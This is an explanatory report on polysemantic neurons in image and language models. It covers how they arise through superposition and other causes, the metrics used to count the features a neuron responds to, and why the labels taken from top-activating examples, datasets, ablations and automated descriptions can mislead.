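# Polysemantic neurons and how training changes them

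## What a polysemantic neuron is

A polysemantic neuron is a unit of a trained neural network that responds to several unrelated things. For example, a well-known neuron in an image classifier responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Someone who looked only at the cat pictures would label it a cat neuron, and would then be unable to explain why it responds to cars.

Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside trained networks, have found polysemantic neurons in image classifiers and language models. These neurons are a problem because a neuron is the obvious place to start, with a single output that is easy to record. Bereska and Gavves (2024) point out in their survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review* that if every neuron stood for one recognisable thing, explaining a whole network would be no harder than describing each neuron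 and its connections.

### What a neuron computes

A neural network is a stack of layers of neurons. A neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through an activation function. A common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. With ReLU, the neuron's output is ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) describes this geometrically. Each neuron divides the space of possible inputs in two with a flat boundary, whose tilt depends on the weights and whose position depends on the bias. The neuron is off, with an output of zero, on one side of the boundary, and on the other side its output grows with distance from the boundary.

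Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, apply the same weights at every position in the picture. Here "neuron" means the set of positions that share those weights, also called a channel.

This arithmetic allows a neuron to respond to more than one subject. For example, a neuron could have a weight of 2 on a whisker detector, a weight of 2 on a radiator-grille detector, and a bias of −1. A picture with whiskers, for which the whisker detector outputs 1, gives 2 − 1 = 1. A picture with a grille also gives 1. A picture with neither gives −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. A later layer cannot distinguish a cat from a car using this neuron's output alone.

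### Features

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "dog snout" or "text in Korean". This definition is good enough to work with, but it is hard to make precise. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), the basis for much of the later theory, considered three definitions and did not fully commit to any of them.

"Toy Models of Superposition" considers three definitions of a feature. The first counts any function of the input, which is too broad because a neuron's own output is a function of the input, so every neuron would have exactly one feature and none would be polysemantic. The second counts only properties that people can understand. This is too narrow because AlphaFold, the system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might rely on a chemical structure that nobody yet understands. The paper's working definition, which it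 concedes is slightly circular, is that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. Bereska and Gavves prefer to define a feature as any part of the network's representation that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors.

Calling a neuron polysemantic means comparing it with some list of features, so the choice of list matters. In practice, the list usually consists of things people recognise.

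A neuron's output is a number, and researchers say that the neuron responds to a feature when the feature reliably raises that number. To find such features, they can search a dataset for the inputs that give the highest outputs, or start from random noise and adjust the pixels step by step until the output is high. The synthetic picture is evidence of what causes a high output, because each adjustment was made to raise it. The dataset search shows how the neuron behaves on real pictures, and whether other kinds of pictures also raise its output.

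### One meaning or several

A monosemantic neuron responds to one coherent feature. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a good example from InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. The neuron responds to dog heads, whichever way the dog is facing, and the network's wiring supports this description. Over three layers, the network keeps two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, which inhibit each other. Later neurons take input from both.

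The cat-and-car neuron is unit 55 of layer mixed4e in the same network. Its synthetic pictures contain a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, each as a separate thing. Olah and colleagues therefore reject the idea that the neuron detects something subtle that cats and cars share, such as a curve or a sheen.

A neuron that responds only to different appearances of one thing is multifaceted, not polysemantic. The dog-head neuron, for example, fires for pictures that look quite different from one another. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) describes a "grocery store" neuron that responds to rows of produce, a scene with a cashier and a shop front seen from the car park. The cat-and-car neuron is polysemantic because it responds to more than one kind of thing.

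It is not always easy to tell a polysemantic neuron from a monosemantic one. Nguyen and his co-authors found a neuron whose synthetic picture looked like a turtle blended with a scuba diver. The 15 photographs that activated it most included turtles and divers, but also whales and sharks, and they suggested that "something underwater" might be a better description. They could not tell whether the neuron really mixed separate concepts or whether their method had failed to separate the pictures into clean groups. Two further visualisation techniques did not settle the question. A neuron's classification can therefore change from polysemantic to monosemantic when somebody thinks of a better label, so any count of polysemantic neurons depends partly on the labels people have thought of.

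When a neuron really does mix several meanings, its connections are harder to interpret. Olah and colleagues observe that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the one connection between them is effectively 25 connections, which nobody can consider one at a time.

### Why a neuron should mean anything

A single neuron won't necessarily line up with a feature. A layer's outputs at one moment can be represented as a point in a space with one axis for each neuron. A direction in that space is a fixed mixture of neurons. Elhage and colleagues treat features as directions, and the more strongly a feature is present, the further the point moves along its direction. The axes make up the neuron basis, but a feature could lie along any other direction in the space instead.

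In a purely linear layer, the axes would have no special significance. If the layer's outputs are multiplied by an invertible matrix M, such as a rotation, and the weights applied to them are multiplied by the inverse, M⁻¹, the network still computes the same result, but each axis now carries a different mixture of the original outputs. This is why Elhage and colleagues see no reason to inspect the individual axes of a word embedding, the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a word.

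An activation function that acts on each neuron separately breaks the symmetry. Suppose two neurons have totals of 3 and −1 before the ReLU, so their outputs are 3 and 0. If we rotate the pair by a quarter turn before applying the ReLU, it becomes (1, 3), which the ReLU leaves unchanged because both numbers are positive. Rotating back then gives (3, −1) instead of (3, 0). Because the rotation changes the result, the network treats the neuron axes differently from other directions, and they are called a privileged basis. The neurons of convolutional networks have a privileged basis, and so do the neurons in the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) of language models, the blocks that apply an activation function to each unit. The residual stream, the main channel that carries information between a language model's layers, does not have one.

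A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with neurons but does not guarantee it. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah's team reported that random directions in a layer of InceptionV1 often looked interpretable, but less often than the neurons did, which is consistent with a weak tendency of this kind.

### Polysemanticity is not superposition

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to two or more unrelated features. Many writers use "polysemanticity" almost interchangeably with "superposition", which causes a good deal of confusion. Superposition is a property of a whole layer, which represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap.

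Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two unrelated features, with strengths a and b. One neuron outputs 2a + b and the other outputs a + 2b. Both are polysemantic, because each responds to both features. But there is no superposition, because two features fit into two dimensions, and the next layer can recover a exactly by doubling the first output, subtracting the second and dividing by three. Superposition occurs when the same two neurons must also represent a third feature. Two numbers cannot in general determine three, so the network can tell the features apart well enough only if they seldom appear together.

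Olah and colleagues found what looks like a natural example of polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1. One layer has a neuron dedicated to cars, which responds to wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and car windows at the top. The next layer has no such neuron and instead spreads the car feature across several neurons that mostly detect dogs. This mixing is hard to attribute to a failure to tell cars from dogs, because the network had already separated cars from everything else. Their explanation is that mixing frees a neuron for another feature, and later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear in the same picture.

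Superposition can also occur where there are no neurons in the strict sense, as in a word embedding. In a layer that does have neurons, superposition makes some of them represent more than one feature because there are more features than neurons, though others may still represent only one.

Training can lead to a polysemantic neuron by at least three routes:

- The layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so features have to share neurons. Why a network gains by this is a matter of how rare and how important the features are.
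- The layer has room for every feature, but the feature directions lie at an angle to the neuron axes, as in the example with 2a + b. Each neuron then picks up a part of several features.
- Two features happen to overlap on one neuron early on, perhaps because of the random starting weights, and training fixes the overlap in place although spare neurons were available. Researchers call this incidental polysemanticity and have studied it in very small networks.

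Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, add noise as another cause of polysemanticity. Dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training, may lead a network to keep copies of a feature on several neurons, which then carry other features as well. These causes call for different remedies. A wider layer would ease a shortage of dimensions, but it would not by itself turn the feature directions back towards the axes.

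To look for features that do not line up with neurons, researchers often train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the recorded outputs x of a layer. The SAE converts x into a longer list z of mostly zero entries, then rebuilds x as a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by its entry in z. In the basic version that Bereska and colleagues use, training minimises ‖x − x′‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where x′ is the rebuilt output, ‖z‖₁ is the total size of the entries in z, and λ sets how heavily that total counts against accuracy. Researchers hope that each direction in the resulting dictionary stands for one feature, but they have to check this afterwards because training rewards only accuracy and sparsity.

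### Where the idea came from

Neuroscientists had already found neurons like this in brains. According to Black and colleagues, neuroscience held for about a century to the "neuron doctrine", the view that understanding a brain means understanding the responses of its individual cells. Cells in the prefrontal cortex did not fit this view well. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* credits Rigotti and colleagues with coining the term "mixed selectivity" for the capacity of such a cell to encode a combination of variables. Neuroscientists tend to see this as a strength. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* describes work on monkeys in which cells tuned to non-linear mixtures gave the population a higher-dimensional code, which lets a simple linear readout make more distinctions. Black and colleagues treat mixed selectivity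 as another name for polysemanticity, but the match is loose, since a cell that signals a particular combination of colour and place differs from a unit that fires for either a cat or a car. They name two works as perhaps the first to explicitly identify such neurons in artificial networks. One is the 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues, who wrote that some hidden neurons seemed to be "an amalgam of very different, high level concepts". The other is *Feature Visualization*, which introduced unit 55 of mixed4e and concluded that neurons "are not necessarily the right semantic units". *Zoom In* lists "polysemantic" in its glossary, among terms it describes as new or uncommon.

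Researchers have since asked how much these neurons damage explanations built on single units, and what role training plays in producing them. On the first question, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, warn that units which respond to mixtures of unrelated patterns can undermine such explanations. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), however, report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the MLP neurons of language models give as sparse a description as SAEs do. On the second, Elhage and colleagues asked why clean neurons are common in some models and tasks but extremely rare in others, and Olah and colleagues hoped that someone might train networks without polysemantic neurons from the start.

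## How researchers count the features a neuron responds to

To find out whether a way of training produces fewer polysemantic neurons, researchers have to count the features a neuron responds to. They have no agreed method for this, mainly because nobody knows which features a large network represents. They can check a count against a correct answer only in tiny networks where they chose the features themselves. In other networks, the count depends on what they use in place of a known list of features, such as a dataset's class labels, the similarity between pictures as measured by a second network, or the dictionary of an SAE.

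### How finely to divide the features

The count also depends on how specific the list's entries are, so it can change even when the neuron's behavior stays the same. A neuron that responds to cats and dogs is monosemantic if the list has a single entry for mammals. It responds to two features if the list has an entry for each species, and to dozens if there is an entry for each breed.

Bereska and colleagues compare the problem to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets shorter. They tested whether an SAE would likewise keep finding more features as its dictionary grew. Their network had 64 hidden neurons and learned three tasks, each of which was to tell whether four particular bits contained an odd or even number of ones. They then trained SAEs with dictionaries from half to 16 times the width of the layer. With a moderate sparsity penalty λ, of 0.1 or more, the number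 of features levelled off. With λ at 0.01 it kept rising, because the SAE split single features into ever finer pieces, and with λ at 10 the SAE suppressed the features altogether. So the count can level off, but only if the researcher chooses a suitable penalty. That is easier in a toy task, whose design limits the number of meaningful features, than in a language model.

### The Polysemanticity Index

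Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, score a neuron by whether its top-activating examples fall into separate groups that have names. They collect the 50 image patches that give a neuron its highest outputs and pass them through CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text. CLIP turns each patch into a list of 512 numbers, and similar patches get similar lists. A standard clustering algorithm, k-means, then sorts the patches into two, three, four or five clusters, and Gupta and Kumar keep whichever number separates the patches best. They compute three scores from the result:

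- Cluster quality, S. For each patch, a is the average distance to the other patches in its cluster, and b is the average distance to the patches in the nearest other cluster. The patch scores (b − a) / max(a, b), and S is the average over all patches. A patch with a = 0.2 and b = 0.5 scores 0.6.
- Label alignment, Q. This is the normalised mutual information between the clusters and the class labels of the original pictures, Q = 2I / (H₁ + H₂). I measures how much the cluster reveals about the label, and H₁ and H₂ are the entropies of the labels and the clusters. Q is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly.
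- Distinctness, D. CLIP compares the average patch of each cluster with 1,602 short text prompts. D is the gap between the best match and the second-best match, averaged over the clusters. A large gap means that one description fits a cluster clearly better than any other.

All three scores can be above zero by chance, so Gupta and Kumar recalculate each one on 20 randomised versions of the data to get a chance mean μ and standard deviation σ. They convert the real score X into z = (X − μ)/σ and then into 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which is 0.5 at chance level and approaches 1 as the evidence gets stronger. The Polysemanticity Index is the product of the three converted scores. A neuron at chance on all three gets 0.5³ = 0.125. A neuron with converted scores of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5 gets only 0.43, because the one weak score halves the product.

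Gupta and Kumar applied the index to ResNet-50, an image classifier. In its last block of layers, a real neuron outscored a randomised one in about 99% of comparisons (one sentence of the paper gives 60%, apparently by mistake). The last block also scored higher than the block before it, so they conclude that polysemanticity grows with depth. That conclusion is shaky, because two of the three scores are higher for clusters that match class labels or have clear names. The top-scoring neurons in the last block respond to things like dog faces and car wheels, while those in the earlier block respond to fur, stripes and latticework. A neuron that responded to two textures without clear names would score low even if the textures were unrelated.

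The formulas have other gaps. D measures whether each cluster has a clear name, but not whether different clusters have different names. Q depends on how finely the dataset's labels are divided, so if dog breeds are labelled separately, a neuron that responds to two breeds can score as high on Q as one that responds to dogs and cars. The chance level for S is also puzzling. Gupta and Kumar produce it by rotating all of a neuron's CLIP lists together. S depends only on distances, which rotation doesn't change, so the rotated data should give the same S as the real data. Yet they report that S perfectly separates real neurons from randomised ones, so their code presumably differs from the description.

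Despite its name, the index does not count features. The clustering always returns at least two clusters, even for a neuron that responds to one feature, and a low index is the only hint that a neuron has just one. The ranking of neurons is also unstable. When Gupta and Kumar used 40 patches instead of 50, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.42 with the old one, and with 10 patches the correlation was 0.21. When they changed CLIP's text encoder, the new D scores also had a correlation of 0.21 with the originals.

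Gupta and Kumar also ran a causal test on ten high-scoring neurons, replacing the patch of a picture that activated each neuron most. A different patch from the same cluster raised the neuron's output, while a patch from its other cluster lowered it significantly. They take this as evidence that the clusters are real. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the neuron responds to both clusters, since patches from both are among its top 50 and should activate it strongly.

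### The MonoSemanticity score

A simpler approach is to ask how alike the pictures are that a unit responds to. Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, do this without picking a fixed number of top pictures. A separate image network, usually one called DINOv2, turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the similarity sₙₘ of pictures n and m is the cosine of the angle between their lists. Pach and colleagues rescale the unit's outputs so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, and call the result aₙ. Each pair of pictures gets the weight aₙaₘ, which is large only if the unit responds strongly to both. The MonoSemanticity score is the weighted average of the similarities:

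MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ, summed over all pairs of different pictures.

For example, suppose two cat pictures have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to a car picture, and the fourth picture is of a wall. A unit that outputs 1 for both cats and 0 for the car and the wall scores 0.9. A unit that outputs 1 for the cats and the car and 0 for the wall scores (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3 = 0.37.

The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. This must be a mistake, because the paper describes a weighted average and reports scores as high as 1.00. In the example, the printed formula gives the clean unit 0.15 and the mixed unit 0.18, which puts them in the wrong order.

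To check the score against human judgment, Pach and colleagues showed people the 16 top pictures for each of two units and asked which set looked more focused on one thing. Across 1,000 questions, the majority answer matched the score 79% of the time. Agreement was near chance (55.7%) when the two scores were within 0.1 of each other and rose above 90% when they were far apart.

This is good evidence that the score works for the units of an SAE, but it is much less useful for the network's original units. In every layer of CLIP that Pach and colleagues measured, the original units had an average score of 0.0135, with a standard deviation of 0.0004 or less. When they used a version of CLIP instead of DINOv2 to measure similarity, the original units all scored between 0.47 and 0.50. So the score hardly distinguishes one original unit from another, and its level depends on which network measures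 similarity.

The likely reason is that these units are coordinates of the residual stream or of CLIP's final output. They have no activation function of their own, so they are not neurons in the sense used in this report. Their values can be positive or negative, and after rescaling, most pictures probably have middling values and get similar weights. The score is then close to the average similarity between pairs of pictures in the dataset. The paper's comparison is therefore weak evidence about the MLP neurons of the same model.

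The score is also biased toward units that respond to narrow categories. Pach and colleagues trained an SAE with five nested levels on photographs of plants and animals, and found that the average score rose from 0.06 at the broadest level to 0.24 at the finest. Units at the finer levels tended to respond to more closely related species. A unit that responded to all birds and nothing else would be coherent, but it would score lower than a unit for one family of birds. A multifaceted neuron, such as the one for grocery stores, would score lower for the same reason.

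A low score also doesn't show whether a unit responds to two groups of similar pictures or to a mix of pictures with little in common. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these cases by measuring clarity and polysemanticity separately.

### Effective features

Both of those measures score one unit at a time. Bereska and colleagues instead estimate how many features a whole layer represents and divide by the number of neurons. They train an SAE on the layer, run many inputs through it, and add up the size of each dictionary entry's activations. Entry i's share of the grand total is pᵢ. They then compute the entropy of the shares and take its exponential:

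H(p) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

F = exp(H(p))

ψ = F/N

F is the number of effective features, N is the number of neurons, and ψ (psi) is the number of effective features per neuron. Ecologists use the same formula to count the effective number of species in a habitat, so that a species with three surviving members adds little to the total.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and its SAE has four features, with shares of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The entropy is 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.230 + 0.230 = 1.168, so F = e^1.168 ≈ 3.2 and ψ ≈ 1.6. If the four features had equal shares, F would be 4 and ψ would be 2. If one feature had nearly all the activation, F would be close to 1.

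Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, and treat any ψ above 1 as superposition. This interpretation is imprecise, because a layer would need four dimensions to keep the example's four independent features exactly separable, no matter how rarely the last two appeared. F is better understood as a measure of how widely a layer spreads its activity over the dictionary.

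ψ is an average over a layer, and it does not tell us how many features any given neuron has. The calculation uses only the activity of the SAE and never looks at which neurons take part in which feature. In the example, one neuron might respond to a single feature and the other to three, or both might respond to all four. ψ would be 1.6 either way. It can even miss polysemanticity completely. The earlier layer with outputs 2a + b and a + 2b has two polysemantic neurons, but if its two features have equal shares then F = 2 and ψ = 1, the same as for a layer with one feature on each neuron.

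To test the measure, Bereska and colleagues built 100 toy models to compress 20 known features into five neurons and then reconstruct them. The features appeared more often in some models than in others. The team first computed reference values of ψ from the models' weights, which is possible only when the features are known. They then trained SAEs on the models' activations, as a researcher would have to do with a real network, and computed ψ from the SAEs. The two sets of values correlated at r = 0.94. An older measure based on the size of the weights worked equally well on the true weights but failed on the SAEs, giving values between 0.1 and 0.7 when the correct values were between 1 and 4.

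The correlation of 0.94 means that the SAE mostly preserves the ordering of the models, but F may still differ from the true number of features. The toy features also suited an SAE unusually well because each was a direction that was often inactive.

A second test used small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences. When Bereska and colleagues compressed the reversal model from 45 dimensions, ψ rose from about 0.3 to 1. Further compression ruined the model's performance without raising ψ. They suggest that such tasks need most features on most inputs, so the model cannot use superposition and a working measure should not find any.

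In real language models, the absolute numbers are much less reliable. For one MLP layer of Pythia-70M, a small open language model, the SAE had about 21,000 active features. The paper's text gives 5,600 effective features for this layer, but a caption gives 10,000. Even the value of N is debatable, because the SAE's input is the 512 numbers that the MLP passes to the residual stream, not the outputs of the MLP's neurons.

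Bereska and colleagues advise using the measure, F, to compare networks under the same SAE settings, not as a literal count. They use it this way to study dropout and adversarial training. The comparison is fair only if the SAE works equally well on both networks. If a training regime makes activations harder to reconstruct, F may fall for that reason alone. Useless extra dictionary entries can raise it.

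### When a shared word looks like a mixed meaning

Language models pose a further problem because the same word can have unrelated meanings. If a neuron responds to "bank" in a sentence about loans and in a sentence about a river, a standard measure may count two unrelated features, even though the neuron might be detecting only the word.

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, designed an experiment to distinguish between the two explanations. They chose 407 nouns and verbs with at least two distinct senses from a collection of sentences in which annotators had marked the sense of each word. They paired sentences to cover every combination of same or different word and same or different meaning. For each pair, they measured how similar the MLP neurons' outputs were at the chosen words.

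In all nine language models the researchers tested, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, the same word used with two different meanings produced more similar activity than two different words with the same meaning. The researchers measured this gap by subtracting the synonym similarity from the same-word similarity and dividing by the full range between the most and least similar conditions. In GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, this ratio fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so word form mattered less in later layers, but still more than meaning.

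The researchers next looked at single neurons in GPT-2. They labelled a neuron a form detector for a word if it responded reliably whenever the word appeared and much less to other words. Separately, they compared each neuron's outputs for a word's two senses and divided the difference between the averages by the spread within each sense. They called the neuron sense-blind if the result was below 0.5 and sense-selective if it was above 2. Of the form detectors, 67.3% were sense-blind and 0.1% were sense-selective.

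Part of this result follows from how the researchers chose the neurons. A neuron that responded to only one sense of "bank" would respond unevenly across sentences containing "bank", so it would be unlikely to qualify as a form detector. Sense-selective neurons are also rare throughout GPT-2, making up under 1% of all MLP neurons.

Their ablation test is more persuasive. When they replaced the outputs of sense-selective neurons with average values, GPT-2's accuracy at telling senses apart fell from 73% to 65%. Doing the same to an equal number of sense-blind neurons lowered accuracy by less than one point.

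Earlier counts of polysemantic neurons in language models are therefore probably too high, though it is hard to say by how much. Among neurons that a standard score flagged as polysemantic, about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated them shared a word. But this figure applies only to words with several senses, and it counts pairs of inputs, not neurons. When Ait Hou and Hwa adjusted the score for form detectors, between 6.5% and 10.4% of the flagged neurons no longer counted as polysemantic. They regard this as a lower bound because the adjustment covers only the 50 strongest form detectors for each word.

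SAEs do not remove the problem. Between 18% and 36% of the SAE features active for these words responded to both senses alike, and a dictionary four times as large gave nearly the same proportion for GPT-2. This affects ψ in the opposite direction, because F counts an SAE feature that fires for both senses of "bank" once, whereas a list of meanings would count two.

But not all of these features detect particular words. Ait Hou and Hwa's main example responds about equally to both senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "kick", and is active on 47.5% of inputs. They say it encodes lexical form, but a feature active on so many inputs cannot be detecting any particular word.

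A neuron that responds to every use of "bank" is monosemantic if researchers count words and polysemantic if they count meanings, so the problem is partly how finely they divide features. Ait Hou and Hwa object mainly to treating such a neuron as evidence of superposition. They recommend checking whether a unit's top-activating examples all contain the same word and, if they do, testing whether it responds differently to the word's different senses.

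## What trained neurons respond to, and how their labels mislead

Researchers usually discover a polysemantic neuron by looking through its top-activating examples and noticing that they fall into unrelated groups. Black and colleagues describe two such neurons. One, in a late layer of InceptionV1, seems to respond to dog noses and metal poles, and perhaps to boats. The other is in GPT-2 Medium. They shaded passages of text by its output and found that it reacted strongly to commas in lists, but also to adjectives such as "small" and "tired" and to prepositions such as "of" and "by".

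Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) describes a neuron that responds to a broader mixture of text. The neuron, one of 512 in a layer of a small language model, was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to websites) and Korean text. These kinds of text have so little vocabulary in common that a shared word can't explain the neuron's activity, whereas it can for a neuron that responds to both senses of "bank".

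In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) searched more systematically for polysemantic neurons. For each of the 2,048 neurons in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, they collected the 100 ImageNet pictures that activated it most. They cropped each picture to the part that activated the neuron and used CLIP to sort the crops into two clusters. If crops from different clusters were much less alike than crops from the same cluster, the neuron was probably polysemantic. A few hundred neurons clearly showed this pattern. Neuron 1929 responds to lipstick and wild boars, neuron 1381 to printed letters and orcas, and neuron 915 to badgers and to the ketchup and mustard in a hot dog. The team also drew five neurons at random and judged three of them polysemantic. Five is too few for an estimate, but the result suggests that a few hundred could be too low.

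People don't always agree about what such a neuron detects. Dreyer and colleagues described neuron 1506 as responding to white spots, either on dark round objects or on the wings of birds. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) describe the same neuron as responding to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. The first description is close to a single visual pattern, while the second lists three unrelated objects. Showing the network white spots on other dark things would help decide between them.

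The search method can also mislabel a neuron that detects one shape as polysemantic. Neuron 271 responds to toy windmills and to dogs, apparently because windmill sails and dog ears are both triangular, but CLIP puts the two kinds of picture in separate clusters.

### The highest outputs show only part of the response

A short list of a neuron's top-activating examples can leave out a whole meaning. In *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, Foote (2024) ran 10,000 texts through GPT-2 small and, for each neuron, kept the first examples (up to 100) that produced at least 75% of its highest known output. Because these weren't necessarily the top 100, the collection included somewhat weaker responses.

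To sort the examples, Foote multiplied each input to the neuron by its weight, giving a list of products for each example. The list shows which inputs made the neuron respond. Foote then grouped examples with similar lists into clusters.

One neuron in layer 7 had six clusters, some of them related. Another had almost 50 examples of a common behavior for every example of a rare one. Ten of those examples picked at random would all show the common behavior about 82% of the time, since (50/51)¹⁰ ≈ 0.82, and someone who saw only those ten would reasonably conclude that the neuron was monosemantic.

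The odds are worse if the rare feature also produces lower outputs, because then it may never reach the top ten. Even the 75% threshold would exclude a feature that drives the neuron to at most half its maximum. Such a feature still matters because the next layer uses all of the neuron's outputs, not only the highest.

### The label changes with the dataset

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) used four collections of text to label units of BERT, an early language model from Google. In a set of Quora questions, the sentences that most activated unit 221 in the last layer asked about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and described an event. In a collection of novels, they described characters pulling a document out of a briefcase or taking a business card from a pocket. Any one of these sets would support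 a confident label, but the three labels would have nothing in common.

Other units behaved similarly. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set was a unit's top ten or a random ten. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top-ten sets and in 14% of the random sets. Across the four collections, a unit had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. The sample was small, with only 25 top-ten sets for single units.

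The labels change partly because each collection covers a narrow range of English. A simple classifier could identify which collection a sentence came from with high accuracy, using BERT's activations alone. They also change because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Bolukbasi and colleagues found patterns for 82% of randomly chosen directions, about as often as for single units. A pattern in a unit's top ten sentences is therefore weak evidence that the unit detects that pattern.

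Some units had more stable associations. The researchers divided sentences into five bands by a unit's output and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the bands. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of unit-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed it in all four collections, though chance would produce almost none.

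The units in this study are coordinates of BERT's final output, not neurons, so it isn't surprising that random directions did equally well. MLP neurons may have more stable labels, but those labels also come from a particular dataset, so the recommendation to test them on several others still applies.

### Switching off a neuron damages other concepts

If a neuron detects a single concept, switching it off should remove that concept and leave everything else alone. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Neurons Speak in Ranges* by treating each class in a labelled dataset as a concept. For each class, they picked the 30% of units with the strongest activations. In GPT-2, the units picked for positive and negative film reviews in the IMDB dataset overlapped by more than 60%, compared with about 30% for two random picks of the same size.

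They use a loose definition of polysemantic, counting any unit they picked for more than one class. Positive and negative reviews are both about films, so a unit that responded to any discussion of films would qualify even though it has only one meaning. The units are also components of the model's hidden state, like the ones in the BERT study, not MLP neurons.

To measure the side effects of switching units off, Haider and colleagues set the picked units in the second-to-last layer to zero and measured accuracy on the target category and on the others. On DBpedia, a dataset of encyclopedia articles sorted into 14 categories, switching off half of GPT-2's units lowered accuracy by 81 percentage points on the target category and by 15 on the others. Switching off 30% of the units in Llama-3.2-3B, a newer model from Meta, lowered it by 99 points on the target and 91 on the others, so the intervention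 hardly singled out the target. BERT's accuracy fell by only 3 points on the target and didn't fall on the others.

Polysemantic units probably don't account for all of this damage. Setting a third or half of a layer's units to zero produces activations unlike any that occurred in training, which could hurt the model's performance even if every unit had a single meaning.

### Automatic descriptions and their scores

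Large models have too many neurons for people to label by hand. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the work in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 writes a description of a neuron. A simulator, also GPT-4, then uses the description to predict the neuron's output on each token (a word or piece of a word) of some test texts. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual outputs.

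These scores are low. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) reports an average of 0.160, where 1 would be perfect, for 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons that OpenAI had published. The descriptions still contain some information. A commercial model called Jev scored 0.197 when it used them to make the predictions, but only 0.017 when Chen shuffled them among neurons.

A rule that ignores the descriptions can also beat GPT-4's score. OpenAI's test texts for each neuron are a mix of top-activating passages and random ones, and the files list the five top-activating passages first. Chen tried a rule that predicts activity on every token of the first five passages and none anywhere else. It scored 0.227 and beat GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons. This means a predictor can score fairly well by identifying which passages activate a neuron, without identifying which words in them do.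 It doesn't mean that GPT-4 took this shortcut, because Chen came up with the rule after seeing the data and GPT-4 wasn't given the order of the passages.

Descriptions can also score well for reasons unrelated to their accuracy. Chen's clearest evidence comes from SAE features, not neurons. In a test called fuzzing, a language model reads a description and a short text with some tokens marked, then judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. Neuronpedia, a public website, stores the results of many such tests. For 500 features of GPT-2 small, it had cropped the texts around the strongest response, so the peak fell exactly on the middle token in 91.3% of the active examples. Answering "yes" whenever the middle token was marked gave a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on active and inactive examples) of 97.9%, compared with 83.8% for the language models that had read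 the descriptions.

The website doesn't store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them from the code. The rule's accuracy drops to 88.0% when the marks on inactive examples have random positions. The language models also showed little sign of relying on the middle token, although only 16 examples per model could have revealed it. In a separate test of predicted outputs, Jev ranked the features similarly on the cropped texts and on texts without the shortcut (a correlation of 0.73), so the shortcut may not change which descriptions score best. But a score of 84% is poor evidence that a description is right if a rule that ignores the description can score higher.

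### What an auditor would miss

Suppose an auditor is checking an image classifier and comes to neuron 1929, which Dreyer and colleagues found responds to both lipstick and wild boars. In this example, the neuron's outputs, which are invented, are between 8 and 10 for pictures of lipstick and between 5 and 7 for pictures of boars. The ten top images therefore all show lipstick, and the auditor labels the neuron "lipstick". The label passes an obvious check, because new pictures of lipstick activate the neuron and pictures of cars and chairs do not.

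The auditor worries that the classifier uses lipstick to classify people as women, and switches off the lipstick neuron. Tests on portraits go well. But the neuron also contributes to the "wild boar" score, with a weight of 0.5. If a picture of a boar used to make the neuron output 6, its "wild boar" score now drops by 3 points. If "wild boar" was ahead of "warthog" by 2 points, the classifier now outputs "warthog".

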